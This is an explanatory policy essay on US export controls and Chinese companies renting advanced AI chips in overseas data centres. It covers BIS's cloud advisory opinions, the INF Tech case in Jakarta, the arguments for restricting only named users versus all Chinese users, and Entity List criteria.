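# Restricting named Chinese users of cloud computing instead of all Chinese access

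## Why renting a chip fell outside the controls on selling it

A named-user control on cloud computing stops companies, institutes or agencies identified by name from renting computing power. In US policy towards China, it addresses a gap in the controls on chip sales. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), out of concern that they would speed up Chinese military and surveillance programmes. For four years after that, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them over the internet in a data centre outside China, usually without breaking US law.

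A government that wants to close this gap can bar named users it considers dangerous, every Chinese company, or every foreign customer. How the gap arose matters to that choice because putting a company on a list restricts only the activities covered by the legal rule behind the list. The US government interpreted its main list of restricted foreign companies as not covering rented chips.

### Renting instead of owning

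A cloud provider owns servers that customers use remotely, paying by the hour or signing up for years. In the most basic form of the service, infrastructure as a service, the customer rents raw processors and storage and runs its own software on them. In 2023 AI-Galaxy, a cloud company in Shanghai, charged $10 an hour for eight Nvidia A100 chips it had bought before the US ban, according to *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips*. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a much larger deal from December 2025, worth $1.2 billion, that gave the Chinese internet company Tencent the use of 15,000 newer Nvidia chips belonging to a Japanese provider.

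A developer can train an AI model without being near the chips. The developer supplies data and a program, and the chips run the program, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model fits the data. The result is a file that the developer can send home over a network or carry in a suitcase. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, intending to build models there on Nvidia chips and take them back to China. Such an arrangement can be set up quickly. In June 2024 Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, put more than 300 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips into a data centre in Brisbane. NDTV reported that a company in Beijing was using them three weeks later.

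Physical possession of chips still matters for some purposes. Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples, but considers the cloud more than sufficient for training leading models and analysing intelligence.

### What export law regulates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR mainly regulate three acts: exporting an item from the United States, reexporting it from one foreign country to another, and transferring it to a new user or use within a country. An item can be a physical good, software, or "technology", which here means technical information such as designs and manuals.

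US jurisdiction over the chips themselves is broad. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the Export Administration Regulations cover everything located in the United States, US-made items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain US parts or derive from US technology. A US-origin chip in Jakarta therefore remains subject to US rules. Shipping it to Shanghai is a reexport and needs a licence, but letting a customer in Shanghai log in to it is not a reexport, because the chip stays in Jakarta.

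BIS uses several kinds of control, and they depend on different facts:

- An item control depends on what the thing is and where it is going. Chips above a set level of performance carry the classification number 3A090, and sending one to China requires a licence, as the think tank behind IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains.
- An end-use control depends on what the item will do. The newest example, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
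- An end-user control depends on who will use the item. The Entity List is a BIS roster of foreign parties, and US exporters need a licence before they send those parties specified goods, software or technology. Inspur, a Chinese maker of servers, has been on it since 2023.
- A US-persons control depends on who is helping. An American citizen, resident or company needs a licence for any service that the person knows will directly assist a chemical weapons programme, for example, even if no controlled item changes hands.

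These controls also differ in what a seller must know to violate them. Item controls and the Entity List apply regardless of what the exporter knew, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) points out. The US-persons control applies only to someone who acts knowingly, although BIS counts being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it.

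### Three opinions on the cloud

BIS applied these categories to the cloud in January 2009, in a letter answering a company's questions. BIS (2009) wrote that providing computing capacity is a service and that the EAR do not cover it, because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software or unpublished manuals on how to connect, it is exporting those items but not the computing capacity. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

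The company also asked who exports the results. When the customer is abroad, the letter identifies no exporter. It treats a customer who takes results out of the cloud as the principal party in the transaction, because that customer gets the main benefit. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a customer abroad "cannot be the exporter". The provider is not the exporter of that data either, unless it acts as the customer's agent. Later summaries tend to describe the customer as the exporter, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did in a 2023 analysis written with the Center for a New American Security.

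In January 2011 BIS applied the same reasoning to the provider's own staff. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States normally counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS concluded that a provider made no deemed export when its foreign technicians could see customers' controlled files, because the provider was not an exporter. Clif Burns, in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), thought this got the rule backwards, because "deemed" means that a person who gives a foreigner access is treated as an exporter without actually being one.

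The third letter, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with programs that customers use in the cloud and never download. BIS found that no software was exported, so no licence was required, even when the users were foreign government bodies and the program was encryption software subject to special limits on government users.

None of these letters concerned AI chips. Latham & Watkins notes that each depends on its own facts and that BIS never intended them as a full set of rules for the cloud. The answers were reasonable for an industry that sold storage and general-purpose computing. From 2022, BIS was controlling chips because of the computations they could perform, but its earlier interpretation still left those computations outside the rules.

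### How a rented chip escaped, step by step

Taken together, the rules and the letters produced this sequence for a chip rented abroad:

1. A data-centre company outside China buys the chip. Whether it needs a licence depends on the country and on where the buyer has its headquarters. In much of the world, a local buyer needed none.
2. A Chinese customer logs in. No item leaves the country or passes to a new owner, so on BIS's reading there is no export, reexport or transfer, and the item control has nothing to apply to.
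3. The customer's identity makes no difference to that result. End-user controls restrict the sending of items too, so even a company on the Entity List could rent. iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company that has been unable to buy US chips since 2019, was paying other companies for access to A100s in 2023, several of its employees said.
4. The customer downloads the finished model. The provider is not the exporter of it.
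5. Only the US-persons control remains. It requires an American who knows that the service supports one of a few forbidden activities, and the provider has no duty to find out.

CSET identified that last control as the only legal basis in the EAR for restricting the service itself, and a weak one. A separately established foreign subsidiary of a US cloud company is not a US person, though its American employees are. A foreign provider could avoid the control by taking Americans off its China sales team.

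Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a US licence to receive an advanced chip anywhere in the world. BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports. A Shanghai company would therefore need a licence to buy a rack of servers and install it in Jakarta, but it could rent every chip in the same rack from an Indonesian owner without one.

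BIS could reach renters indirectly by putting conditions on the sale of the chips. The 2009 letter discusses a precedent for restricting remote use. One exception in the EAR let exporters ship powerful computers without a licence provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria got no access to them, in person or "computationally". BIS told the company that this restriction did not apply to clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. Tan writes that BIS has not historically used its power to attach such conditions for foreign data centres, perhaps because it saw no imminent threat in remote access. BIS also cannot attach licence conditions to a sale that doesn't need a licence.

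### INF Tech and the Jakarta data centre

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported a case that illustrates each step. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the US government barred Nvidia from selling to China. The chips were in a data centre in Jakarta, and the arrangement involved three transactions.

Nvidia first sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Both companies are in the United States, so this was a domestic sale, not an export. Inspur, which the US government put on the Entity List over alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...*. (The same article wrongly reports that the servers went to China; they stayed in Indonesia.) The listing restricted Inspur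 but did not extend to a US company in which Inspur held an indirect minority stake. Aivres's position outside the listing looks less secure now that OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes Aivres as Inspur's own US subsidiary under a new name and mentions federal investigations.

Aivres then sold 32 racks of servers, each with 72 chips (2,304 in total), to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. This was an export, but in practice it needed no licence because the Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 Biden administration rule that would have tightened sales to countries such as Indonesia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered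 Entities* (2026) explains that this leniency covers only requirements that depend on the destination. A Chinese-headquartered buyer would therefore still have needed a licence. Thea Kendler, an export-control official under Biden, told the Journal that the rule would have let the government examine the customers behind such purchases, and that without it, this work is left to the companies.

Finally, Indosat rented the computing to INF Tech. Indosat had bought the racks only after Aivres found INF as a customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen and heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. People from the university reportedly joined the negotiations, but only INF signed. INF intended to use the computing for financial modelling and scientific work such as drug discovery.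 It never has physical access to the chips, so on the 2009 reading it receives a service. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* (2025) reports that lawyers considered this lawful provided that INF did no work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

INF says it does no military research and complies with US export controls. None of these accounts contains evidence to the contrary. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers go through the same checks, and Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive products.

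Tom's Hardware inferred that the deal was legal because Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan were all absent from the Entity List. The inference is sound for Indosat, which could not have received the racks without a licence if it had been listed. It is much weaker for INF, which received only access, and BIS had treated access as a service since 2009. One could still argue that a listed INF would have been the true end user, because the racks were bought with INF already secured as a customer. To stop this rental by listing INF, the government would have needed both a reason to suspect the company and a rule that applied the listing to access.

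The case is also modest in scale. Tan judges 2,300 Blackwell chips enough to adapt an existing leading model through fine-tuning, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Critics of the deal were worried less by what INF was doing than by the Chinese state's power to make any company cooperate with it. On that view, INF's civilian business is no reassurance, and a list of known military users would not address the risk.

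### Four possible scopes

The dispute over INF Tech is at bottom about whom a control should cover. The options run from narrow to wide.

| Scope | Whom it restricts | Example | Would it have covered INF Tech in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parties | Users on a list | The Entity List, for goods, software and technology | No, because it was not on the list |
| Categories | Any user of a certain kind, such as a military-intelligence body | The US-persons control on support for weapons programmes | Only if it did such work |
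| Companies headquartered in China | Every company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there | The licence requirement for buying chips since November 2023 | Yes |
| All foreign users | Every customer who is not a US person | The widest reading of the House's Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote use by any "foreign person" | Yes, along with customers from allied countries |

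With a list, the government identifies the restricted users and the provider checks names, but with a category, the provider has to work out for itself whether a customer belongs. It also matters whether the category is based on headquarters or location, because a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary would be restricted by headquarters but not by location. CSET had already distinguished in 2023 between cutting off any user located in China and cutting off specific problematic actors and uses. It advised against cutting off all users in China, which it thought infeasible under the EAR as they stood.

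Broad rules also have drawbacks. Tan observes that a rule covering only Chinese renters requires someone to identify them, which is difficult because shell companies can hide owners and virtual private networks can hide locations. A rule covering all foreigners avoids much of that difficulty but gives up a great deal of revenue and goodwill.

Precision and coverage help in comparing the scopes. Precision is the share of restricted users whom the policy targets. Coverage is the share of the targeted use that falls under the restriction, measured by the amount of computing because one large renter can matter more than fifty small ones.

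Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad, and that 20 of them do military work, for which they use 100 units of computing. The government lists 12 companies. Nine of these are among the 20, and they account for 60 of the 100 units. The list's precision, the share of restricted companies that do military work, is 9/12, or 75%. Its coverage, the share of military computing it blocks, is 60% if the listed companies don't get around it. A ban on all 400 has a precision of 20/400, or 5%, and a coverage close to 100%, depending on how much computing the military users still obtain through front companies.

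Both figures depend on the government's aim. If it wants to slow Chinese AI development as a whole, all 400 companies are targets. The precision of both the ban and the list then rises to 100%, but the list's coverage falls to the share of the 400 companies' computing that its 12 companies use.

### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: The Biden administration bars the sale to China of US chips above set performance thresholds.
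- October 2023: BIS tightens the thresholds and requires a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records. The requirement takes effect in November.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule. In May it announces that it will not enforce it.
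- 29 September 2025: BIS extends the Entity List to foreign companies that listed parties own by half or more. On 10 November it suspends this Affiliates Rule for a year, after trade talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.
- November 2025: The Wall Street Journal reports the INF Tech case.
- 12 January 2026: The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill goes to the Senate.
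- 15 January 2026: BIS begins to consider some chip sales to China case by case. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) text is that the recipient screen out unauthorised remote users.
- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule on remote access takes effect. It covers data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, and it adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia and four other countries.

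## The case for restricting named users

The main argument for cutting off only particular Chinese cloud users comes from a two-part analysis published in 2023 by CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. About two months before the first part appeared, BIS said it was looking for ways to stop Chinese companies from using cloud providers to get round the chip controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researchers Caution Against Restricting Chinese Access to Cloud Computing Services*. The researchers doubted that cutting off everyone in China was feasible, and warned in CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) that it "may have adverse consequences".

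### Two goals

The researchers began by separating two things a government might want.

Goal 1 is to control any cloud service that gives a user in China access to a chip that the October 2022 rules keep out of the country. The concern is the chip, on the assumption that advanced technology obtained by any Chinese user may well reach the military.

Goal 2 is to stop US cloud providers from supplying any cloud services that support military, security or intelligence work in China, or any cloud services to the organizations that do this work. The concern is who uses the service. CSET's examples are the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and companies complicit in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

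Goal 2 is harsher than Goal 1 for the users it covers. It would stop a PLA institute from renting even ordinary servers, which Goal 1 would allow.

The case against restricting all Chinese access was mostly practical. No other country has an equivalent of the US-persons control, so US companies would have borne most of the cost. Providers did not have to record where their customers were or which chips they used, so BIS could have punished a provider only if it later found that the provider had knowingly broken the rule. CSET also pointed out that Chinese users might have matched the performance of the controlled chips by renting more of the weaker ones.

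The researchers acknowledged that nearly all of this counts against Goal 2 as well. Goal 2 looked more feasible because the law had changed. In December 2022 Congress amended one sentence of the export-control statute, giving BIS clear power over what US persons do in support of "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". For Goal 1, the researchers said only that BIS "arguably" had the power. BIS had written neither power into its regulations, which still covered little more than weapons of mass destruction and the intelligence arms of foreign militaries. In their recommendation, the researchers therefore said only that there "may be" more feasible policies that focus on "specific problematic actors".

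Goal 2 also describes a category and leaves the provider to work out who belongs to it. The move to named users came later that year, when Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers should need a licence to supply very large amounts of computing to anyone on the Entity List. They said explicitly that they did not want to deny access to anyone else.

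Put together, the 2023 case for naming users has four premises:

1. The harm comes mainly from a limited set of users whom the US government can identify.
2. A control on every user in China would not work under existing law.
3. If the United States acts alone, its own providers bear the cost and their customers move to foreign ones.
4. A provider can cut off a rented chip at any moment, so a government can start with a few users and add more when it sees a reason to.

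The conclusion is that the government should restrict the users it has reason to fear and monitor the others. The first and last premises are general claims about the world, while the middle two describe the legal and commercial circumstances of 2023, which have since changed a good deal.

### Does the danger lie with users someone can name?

Early reports suggested that identifiable Chinese organisations were using cloud computing to get around US chip controls. CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) describes how blacklisted organisations, including China's top nuclear weapons laboratory, obtained restricted chips through smuggling and cloud rental. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries. Washington already knew of some of these organisations. The evidence is probably skewed, though,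 because anyone searching for violations is likely to start with organisations already on a list.

The standard objection to restricting only named users is based on military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of having civilian companies and universities share technology with the armed forces. CSET's own researchers conceded that, partly because of this policy, it is nearly impossible to be confident that any Chinese entity is purely commercial. If so, there is no clear way to decide which users belong on a list of military users.

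In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three other advocates cited a more recent CSET study of thousands of the PLA's AI-related contracts. Close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties, so a list of only the big state arms manufacturers would miss most of the suppliers.

But the figure is weaker evidence for a blanket control than the letter suggests, because it measures the share of military suppliers that are civilian, not the share of civilian companies that supply the military. If, to use invented numbers, the PLA had 1,000 AI suppliers, 750 of them civilian, and China had 50,000 civilian technology companies, three-quarters of the suppliers would be civilian but only 1.5% of the civilian companies would be suppliers. CSET also found these suppliers in contracts, so analysts can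 name at least some of them. The letter's other example, the AI developer DeepSeek, is also weak evidence for a blanket control. A senior US official accused DeepSeek of having "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services, which, if true, is a reason to list that company.

Two parts of the objection still stand. The first is that a company with no military business now can take some on later, by choice or under pressure from the state. CSET replied that the US government should keep trying to identify problematic actors while accepting that dealing with Chinese entities always carries some risk. That is candid, but it amounts to admitting that any list will be incomplete.

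The other concerns what happens to a model after it is trained. The letter's signatories say that the Chinese military rapidly adapts commercial AI for its own use. Where that happens, a listed military institute does not need to rent chips for training, because it can take over a model that an unlisted company trained. Listing the institute does not prevent this, and listing the company after the handover is too late to keep that model from the military.

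### If the aim is to slow Chinese AI as a whole

The harm discussed so far is military, security and intelligence use. Many supporters of cloud controls have the broader goal of holding back China's most capable AI in general. A list of military users does very little to achieve that.

The large renters are internet companies. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Based on reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, IAPS calculated that this would raise the country's total supply of advanced AI computing by about 60% in 2026. Cutting off every PLA institute would presumably leave China with most of this rented computing.

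The November 2026 rule has this wider aim. According to its official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media use. Its stated reason is that they do not pose the same threat. CSET had wanted to begin with the harmful users, but the government covered all Chinese companies and exempted a harmless use.

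A named-user control could still serve this aim if it named different users. Few companies can afford to train a leading model. Egan and Heim suggested applying customer checks only above the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and they expected this to cover just a handful of models. A government could list the dozen or so Chinese developers that work at that scale, whether or not they have links to the military, and might cover a large part of the rented computing. The control would still apply only to named users, but its effect would be close to Goal 1. It would also lose much of the narrow approach's appeal, since these companies are among the cloud industry's biggest Chinese customers.

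### Can a wider control work?

According to CSET, in 2023 the US government had no control over some cloud services, whoever the customer was. One example was a service that a French company ran from a data centre in Indonesia and sold without any American taking part.

That analysis looked for a way to regulate the service, whereas the 2026 rule regulates the supply of chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The French company in Indonesia needs US chips, so the rule affects it even if it employs no Americans. The rule also requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. CSET had expected any control to be ineffective without such information.

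The claim that the law rules out a blanket control is therefore out of date for data centres abroad. Arguably it was incomplete even in 2023, because BIS could already attach conditions to licences for exporting chips. The claim is still partly true inside the United States. Tan notes that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even when the company is a foreign firm's subsidiary, and warns that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese customers to rent from American ones. CSET had raised a similar possibility, that an Alibaba Cloud data centre in Virginia could buy advanced chips without breaking the export controls.

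It is too early to tell whether the wider control works in practice. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from the rule's start to get a licence. That period ends in the middle of February 2027.

### Who bears the cost?

US cloud companies stood to lose business from a ban on all Chinese access. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were both offering to rent Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. If Washington had barred only US providers from such deals, the customers could have gone to a foreign competitor.

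The risk that Chinese customers will move to foreign providers is a weaker argument for naming users than it first appears, because customers cut off by a list that binds only Americans can move just as easily as those cut off by a ban. A list costs US providers less than a ban only because it takes away fewer customers. Other governments may not agree about which Chinese companies are complicit in military or surveillance work, as CSET acknowledged, and may not be able to act even if they do. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, testified that allies would need substantially more legal authority to impose controls on end users and services.

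Since November 2026, a Malaysian data centre that depends on Nvidia has been subject to the same licence requirement as an American-owned one next door. The rule's separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts companies with headquarters in the United States if they file monthly reports. Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia reportedly told foreign providers, on its own initiative, to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

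The remaining worry is about American chips more than American clouds. Data-centre owners may turn to Chinese chips if buying from Nvidia means vetting every customer and applying to Washington for licences. Tan takes this seriously because he expects South-East Asia's market for data-centre space to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. But he also reports that Chinese suppliers are severely short of chips to export, so the danger is distant for now. Egan and Heim also feared that a blanket ban would lead China to concentrate on making its own chips. Beijing has since been requiring its technology companies to use more domestic chips anyway, so a cloud ban might speed this up but would not have started it.

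### Does it help that a provider can cut off access?

The official case for the wide rule is consistency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. On that view, letting a Beijing company freely rent a chip it could not import without a licence looks like an oversight.

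Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that renting and owning computing power are different enough to deserve different rules. An exporter cannot take back a chip or control its use once it is in China, and the owner can combine it with others into a large cluster. A renter has computing power only for as long as the provider supplies it. The provider also charges by the hour for each chip, so it knows how much each customer uses without looking at the customer's data. A government could therefore leave most Chinese customers connected, watch for very large users, and have the provider disconnect any that turned out to be dangerous.

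The trouble is that disconnecting a customer does not bring back what it has already made. A developer that has downloaded its finished model loses only the chance to train the next one, so the power to cut it off is worth most if someone uses it before training ends. That requires somebody to notice in time, and Egan and Heim were frank about the difficulties:

- A customer can state a false purpose, and training a model can look much like running one, since both need a great deal of computing.
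- Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see what a customer is doing.
- A customer can split a large project among several accounts or providers to stay below a threshold. Banks met the same trick after US law made them report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers began to break up their payments.

Providers could catch some of this splitting by sharing information, but US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Providers also have a commercial reason not to disconnect customers quickly. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in South-East Asia on contracts of five to seven years, and a provider that has built a data centre to serve such a customer will not want to lose its business.

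All these problems are worse with chips sold to China, which is a good argument for allowing rentals rather than sales. That argument does not settle whether to allow rentals at all, because a company that can neither buy nor rent has less computing power than one that rents from a provider who might someday cut it off.

The plan also depended on the US government being ready to act. Egan and Heim wanted to deny large-scale computing to Entity List parties, use customer checks to learn about everyone else, and extend the restrictions quickly once risks came to light. Instead, Chinese companies rented increasing amounts of computing for three more years before BIS restricted overseas data centres, and it then went straight to a rule covering all of them. The option to extend restrictions is of little use unless a government does enough monitoring to know when to use it.

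Tan offers two further reasons for leaving access open. Washington can use the threat of a cut-off as leverage over Beijing, but loses that leverage once it carries out the threat. US law also allows intelligence agencies to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer using an American cloud may reveal something about its progress. Tan does not settle how much this intelligence is worth. He also says that Chinese companies most likely prefer data centres in third countries because Washington finds it harder to watch them there, which suggests that the customers of most interest to US intelligence are the hardest to monitor.

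### Who favours which scope

With the legal obstacle largely gone, the breadth of a control is more plainly a matter of policy. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, by William Reinsch and Margot Putnam of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, sets out the alternatives. If the government required cloud providers to obtain export licences, the requirement could apply to:

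1. all users,
2. all Chinese users, or
3. selected Chinese users.

They also considered waiting to see whether the problem grew, banning Chinese access only to the controlled chips, and requiring a licence for particular uses such as facial recognition. They thought the licence requirement was the narrowest option but the hardest to run, because it relies on customers to be honest about their intentions.

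Cloud providers tended to like the licensing approach because it is relatively straightforward, Reinsch and Putnam wrote. The two expected it to take the form of an extended Entity List, but acknowledged that companies change their names to escape a listing and the government is always catching up. They still judged an end-user control the most practical choice because the system for it already existed.

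In 2023, researchers mostly leaned towards narrow restrictions. They included CSET, Egan and Heim, and Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023), whose *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* proposed targeted checks on end users. By 2026, researchers' views varied more. Tan would start with strict customer checks on Entity List parties and their affiliates, and have BIS examine licence applications only for clusters big enough to train a leading model. IAPS wants BIS to have authority over every entity located or headquartered in China, and over managed platforms for training AI as well as raw computing. The signatories of the February 2026 letter, who included Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, urged the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act and cited military-civil fusion to argue that civilian companies matter too. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, wants to prohibit access by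 entities that the Chinese Communist Party controls, which could mean a few hundred companies or nearly all Chinese companies, depending on what counts as control.

**Cloud and chip companies** resist broad rules, but they have not united in support of a list of named users. In January 2025 five technology associations warned the Biden administration that its planned rule on AI chips would alienate allies and push them towards other suppliers, according to SIIA, one of the five. ITI (2025), another of the five, which has 80 member companies, told congressional leaders in September that the Remote Access Security Act could harm American competitiveness. It asked Congress to limit new requirements to specific concerns such as computing power, quantum information science and malicious cyber activity. That would narrow the bill by technology and use, but BIS could still cover every Chinese customer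 within those fields. Nvidia argues, in Tan's summary, that wide access to American computing ties foreign developers to American technology.

Members of Congress have voted for a power without settling how widely BIS should use it. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. It covers any "foreign person of concern", which includes the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and every entity located or headquartered there. The House text allows controls where use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The law firm Freshfields notes that BIS would set the details and could limit the controls to certain uses and users. Senators who want to restrict only named users can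 therefore support the same bill as senators who want to shut out every Chinese company.

The Trump administration chose the second of the three CSIS scopes, which covers all Chinese users, with a volume threshold and the exemption for recommender systems. It acted under existing law, without waiting for the Senate. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

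**The Chinese government** rejects the rule. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists. A list of military users would be harder to describe as an attack on a whole industry, but Beijing might not tolerate it any better. In 2025 it retaliated when Washington merely extended existing listings to the companies' majority-owned subsidiaries.

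## Working out which Chinese users to name

BIS needs specific facts about a company to put it on the Entity List; being Chinese is not enough. The facts it needs depend on why the company is a concern. US officials worry for different reasons about a drone maker that sells to the army, a university that rents a few chips and an internet company that trains a leading model, so evidence that would settle one case may be useless in another.

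### The legal test

BIS's *§744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, a section of the EAR, sets the rule for adding a name. BIS must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an entity has been, is, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

This is a fairly low standard of proof. American courts use nearly the same words for the police, who need specific and articulable facts to stop someone in the street, which is far less than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. BIS can act on a significant risk, before any harm occurs, and the section does not require it to publish its facts. The hard part is that the facts must be specific. Beijing may be able to make any Chinese company help the army, but since that applies equally to all of them, it is not a specific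 fact about any one company. If officials take the test seriously, they cannot use it to list every Chinese cloud customer.

The section gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing:

- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening the armed forces of governments that the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism;
- making, servicing or transferring conventional weapons against US interests;
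- obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials verify who has an item and what for;
- behaving in a way that risks breaking the EAR.

China is not a designated sponsor of terrorism, so the second example does not cover suppliers to the PLA. None of the five examples mentions AI or computing. But they are only illustrations, and BIS can rely on the general test alone.

The EAR also define some users by what they do. A company can go on the Entity List without meeting any of these definitions, though one that clearly does is an easier case. BIS's *Part 744 Control Policy*, in its March 2024 text, has two definitions of users and a related rule on supercomputers:

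- A **military end user** is an armed service, a national guard or police force, a government intelligence organisation, or anyone whose activities are intended to support "military end uses". Those uses include building something into a weapon or other military item, and helping to develop, produce, operate or maintain such items.
- A **military-intelligence end user** is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. For China the text names one, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, without limiting the definition to it.
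- For **supercomputers** the EAR define a use and not a user. They restrict sending chips and computers for the development, production, operation or maintenance of a supercomputer in China or destined for it.

The military definition covers private suppliers, but the test is whether their work involves military items, not whether the military is a customer. A company that writes software for controlling combat drones meets it, but one that sells the PLA a tool for translating office documents may not. The supercomputer rule is poorly suited to cloud users, because a Chinese institute that rents an equally powerful cluster in Malaysia is not using a supercomputer in China. BIS can still name the institute. In 2021 it listed seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, including four national centres, for helping to build machines that the military used, according to ITPro's *US limits exports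 to Chinese supercomputing entities*.

### Four grounds for naming a cloud user

**Supplying the armed forces** is the most familiar ground for naming a user. In September 2025 the Commerce Department listed a range of Chinese technology companies that it accused of working with the PLA (FDD, *Commerce Department Targets Chinese Firms Engaged in Military-Civil Fusion*, 2025). The relevant facts are a company's contracts, products and customers.

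Users involved in **surveillance and repression** call for a different search, through the contracts of police forces and security agencies. The legal basis is fairly clear, since §744.11 counts the protection of human rights anywhere in the world as a US foreign policy interest. A good example is iFlytek, the voice-recognition company that BIS listed in 2019 and that rented A100s in 2023. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), iFlytek helped to build China's first mass system for automatically recognising and monitoring voices, and played a key part in surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act cited this CSET study of contracts to the Senate.

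**Helping others evade controls** is a sound basis for listing a chip smuggler. It is harder to apply to the cloud, because for years there was little to evade. A broker who arranged an ordinary rental for a Chinese university in 2024 was not helping anyone break the EAR. This basis has become more useful since November 2026, because an intermediary who conceals a Chinese customer from a data centre may now be helping that customer avoid a licence requirement.

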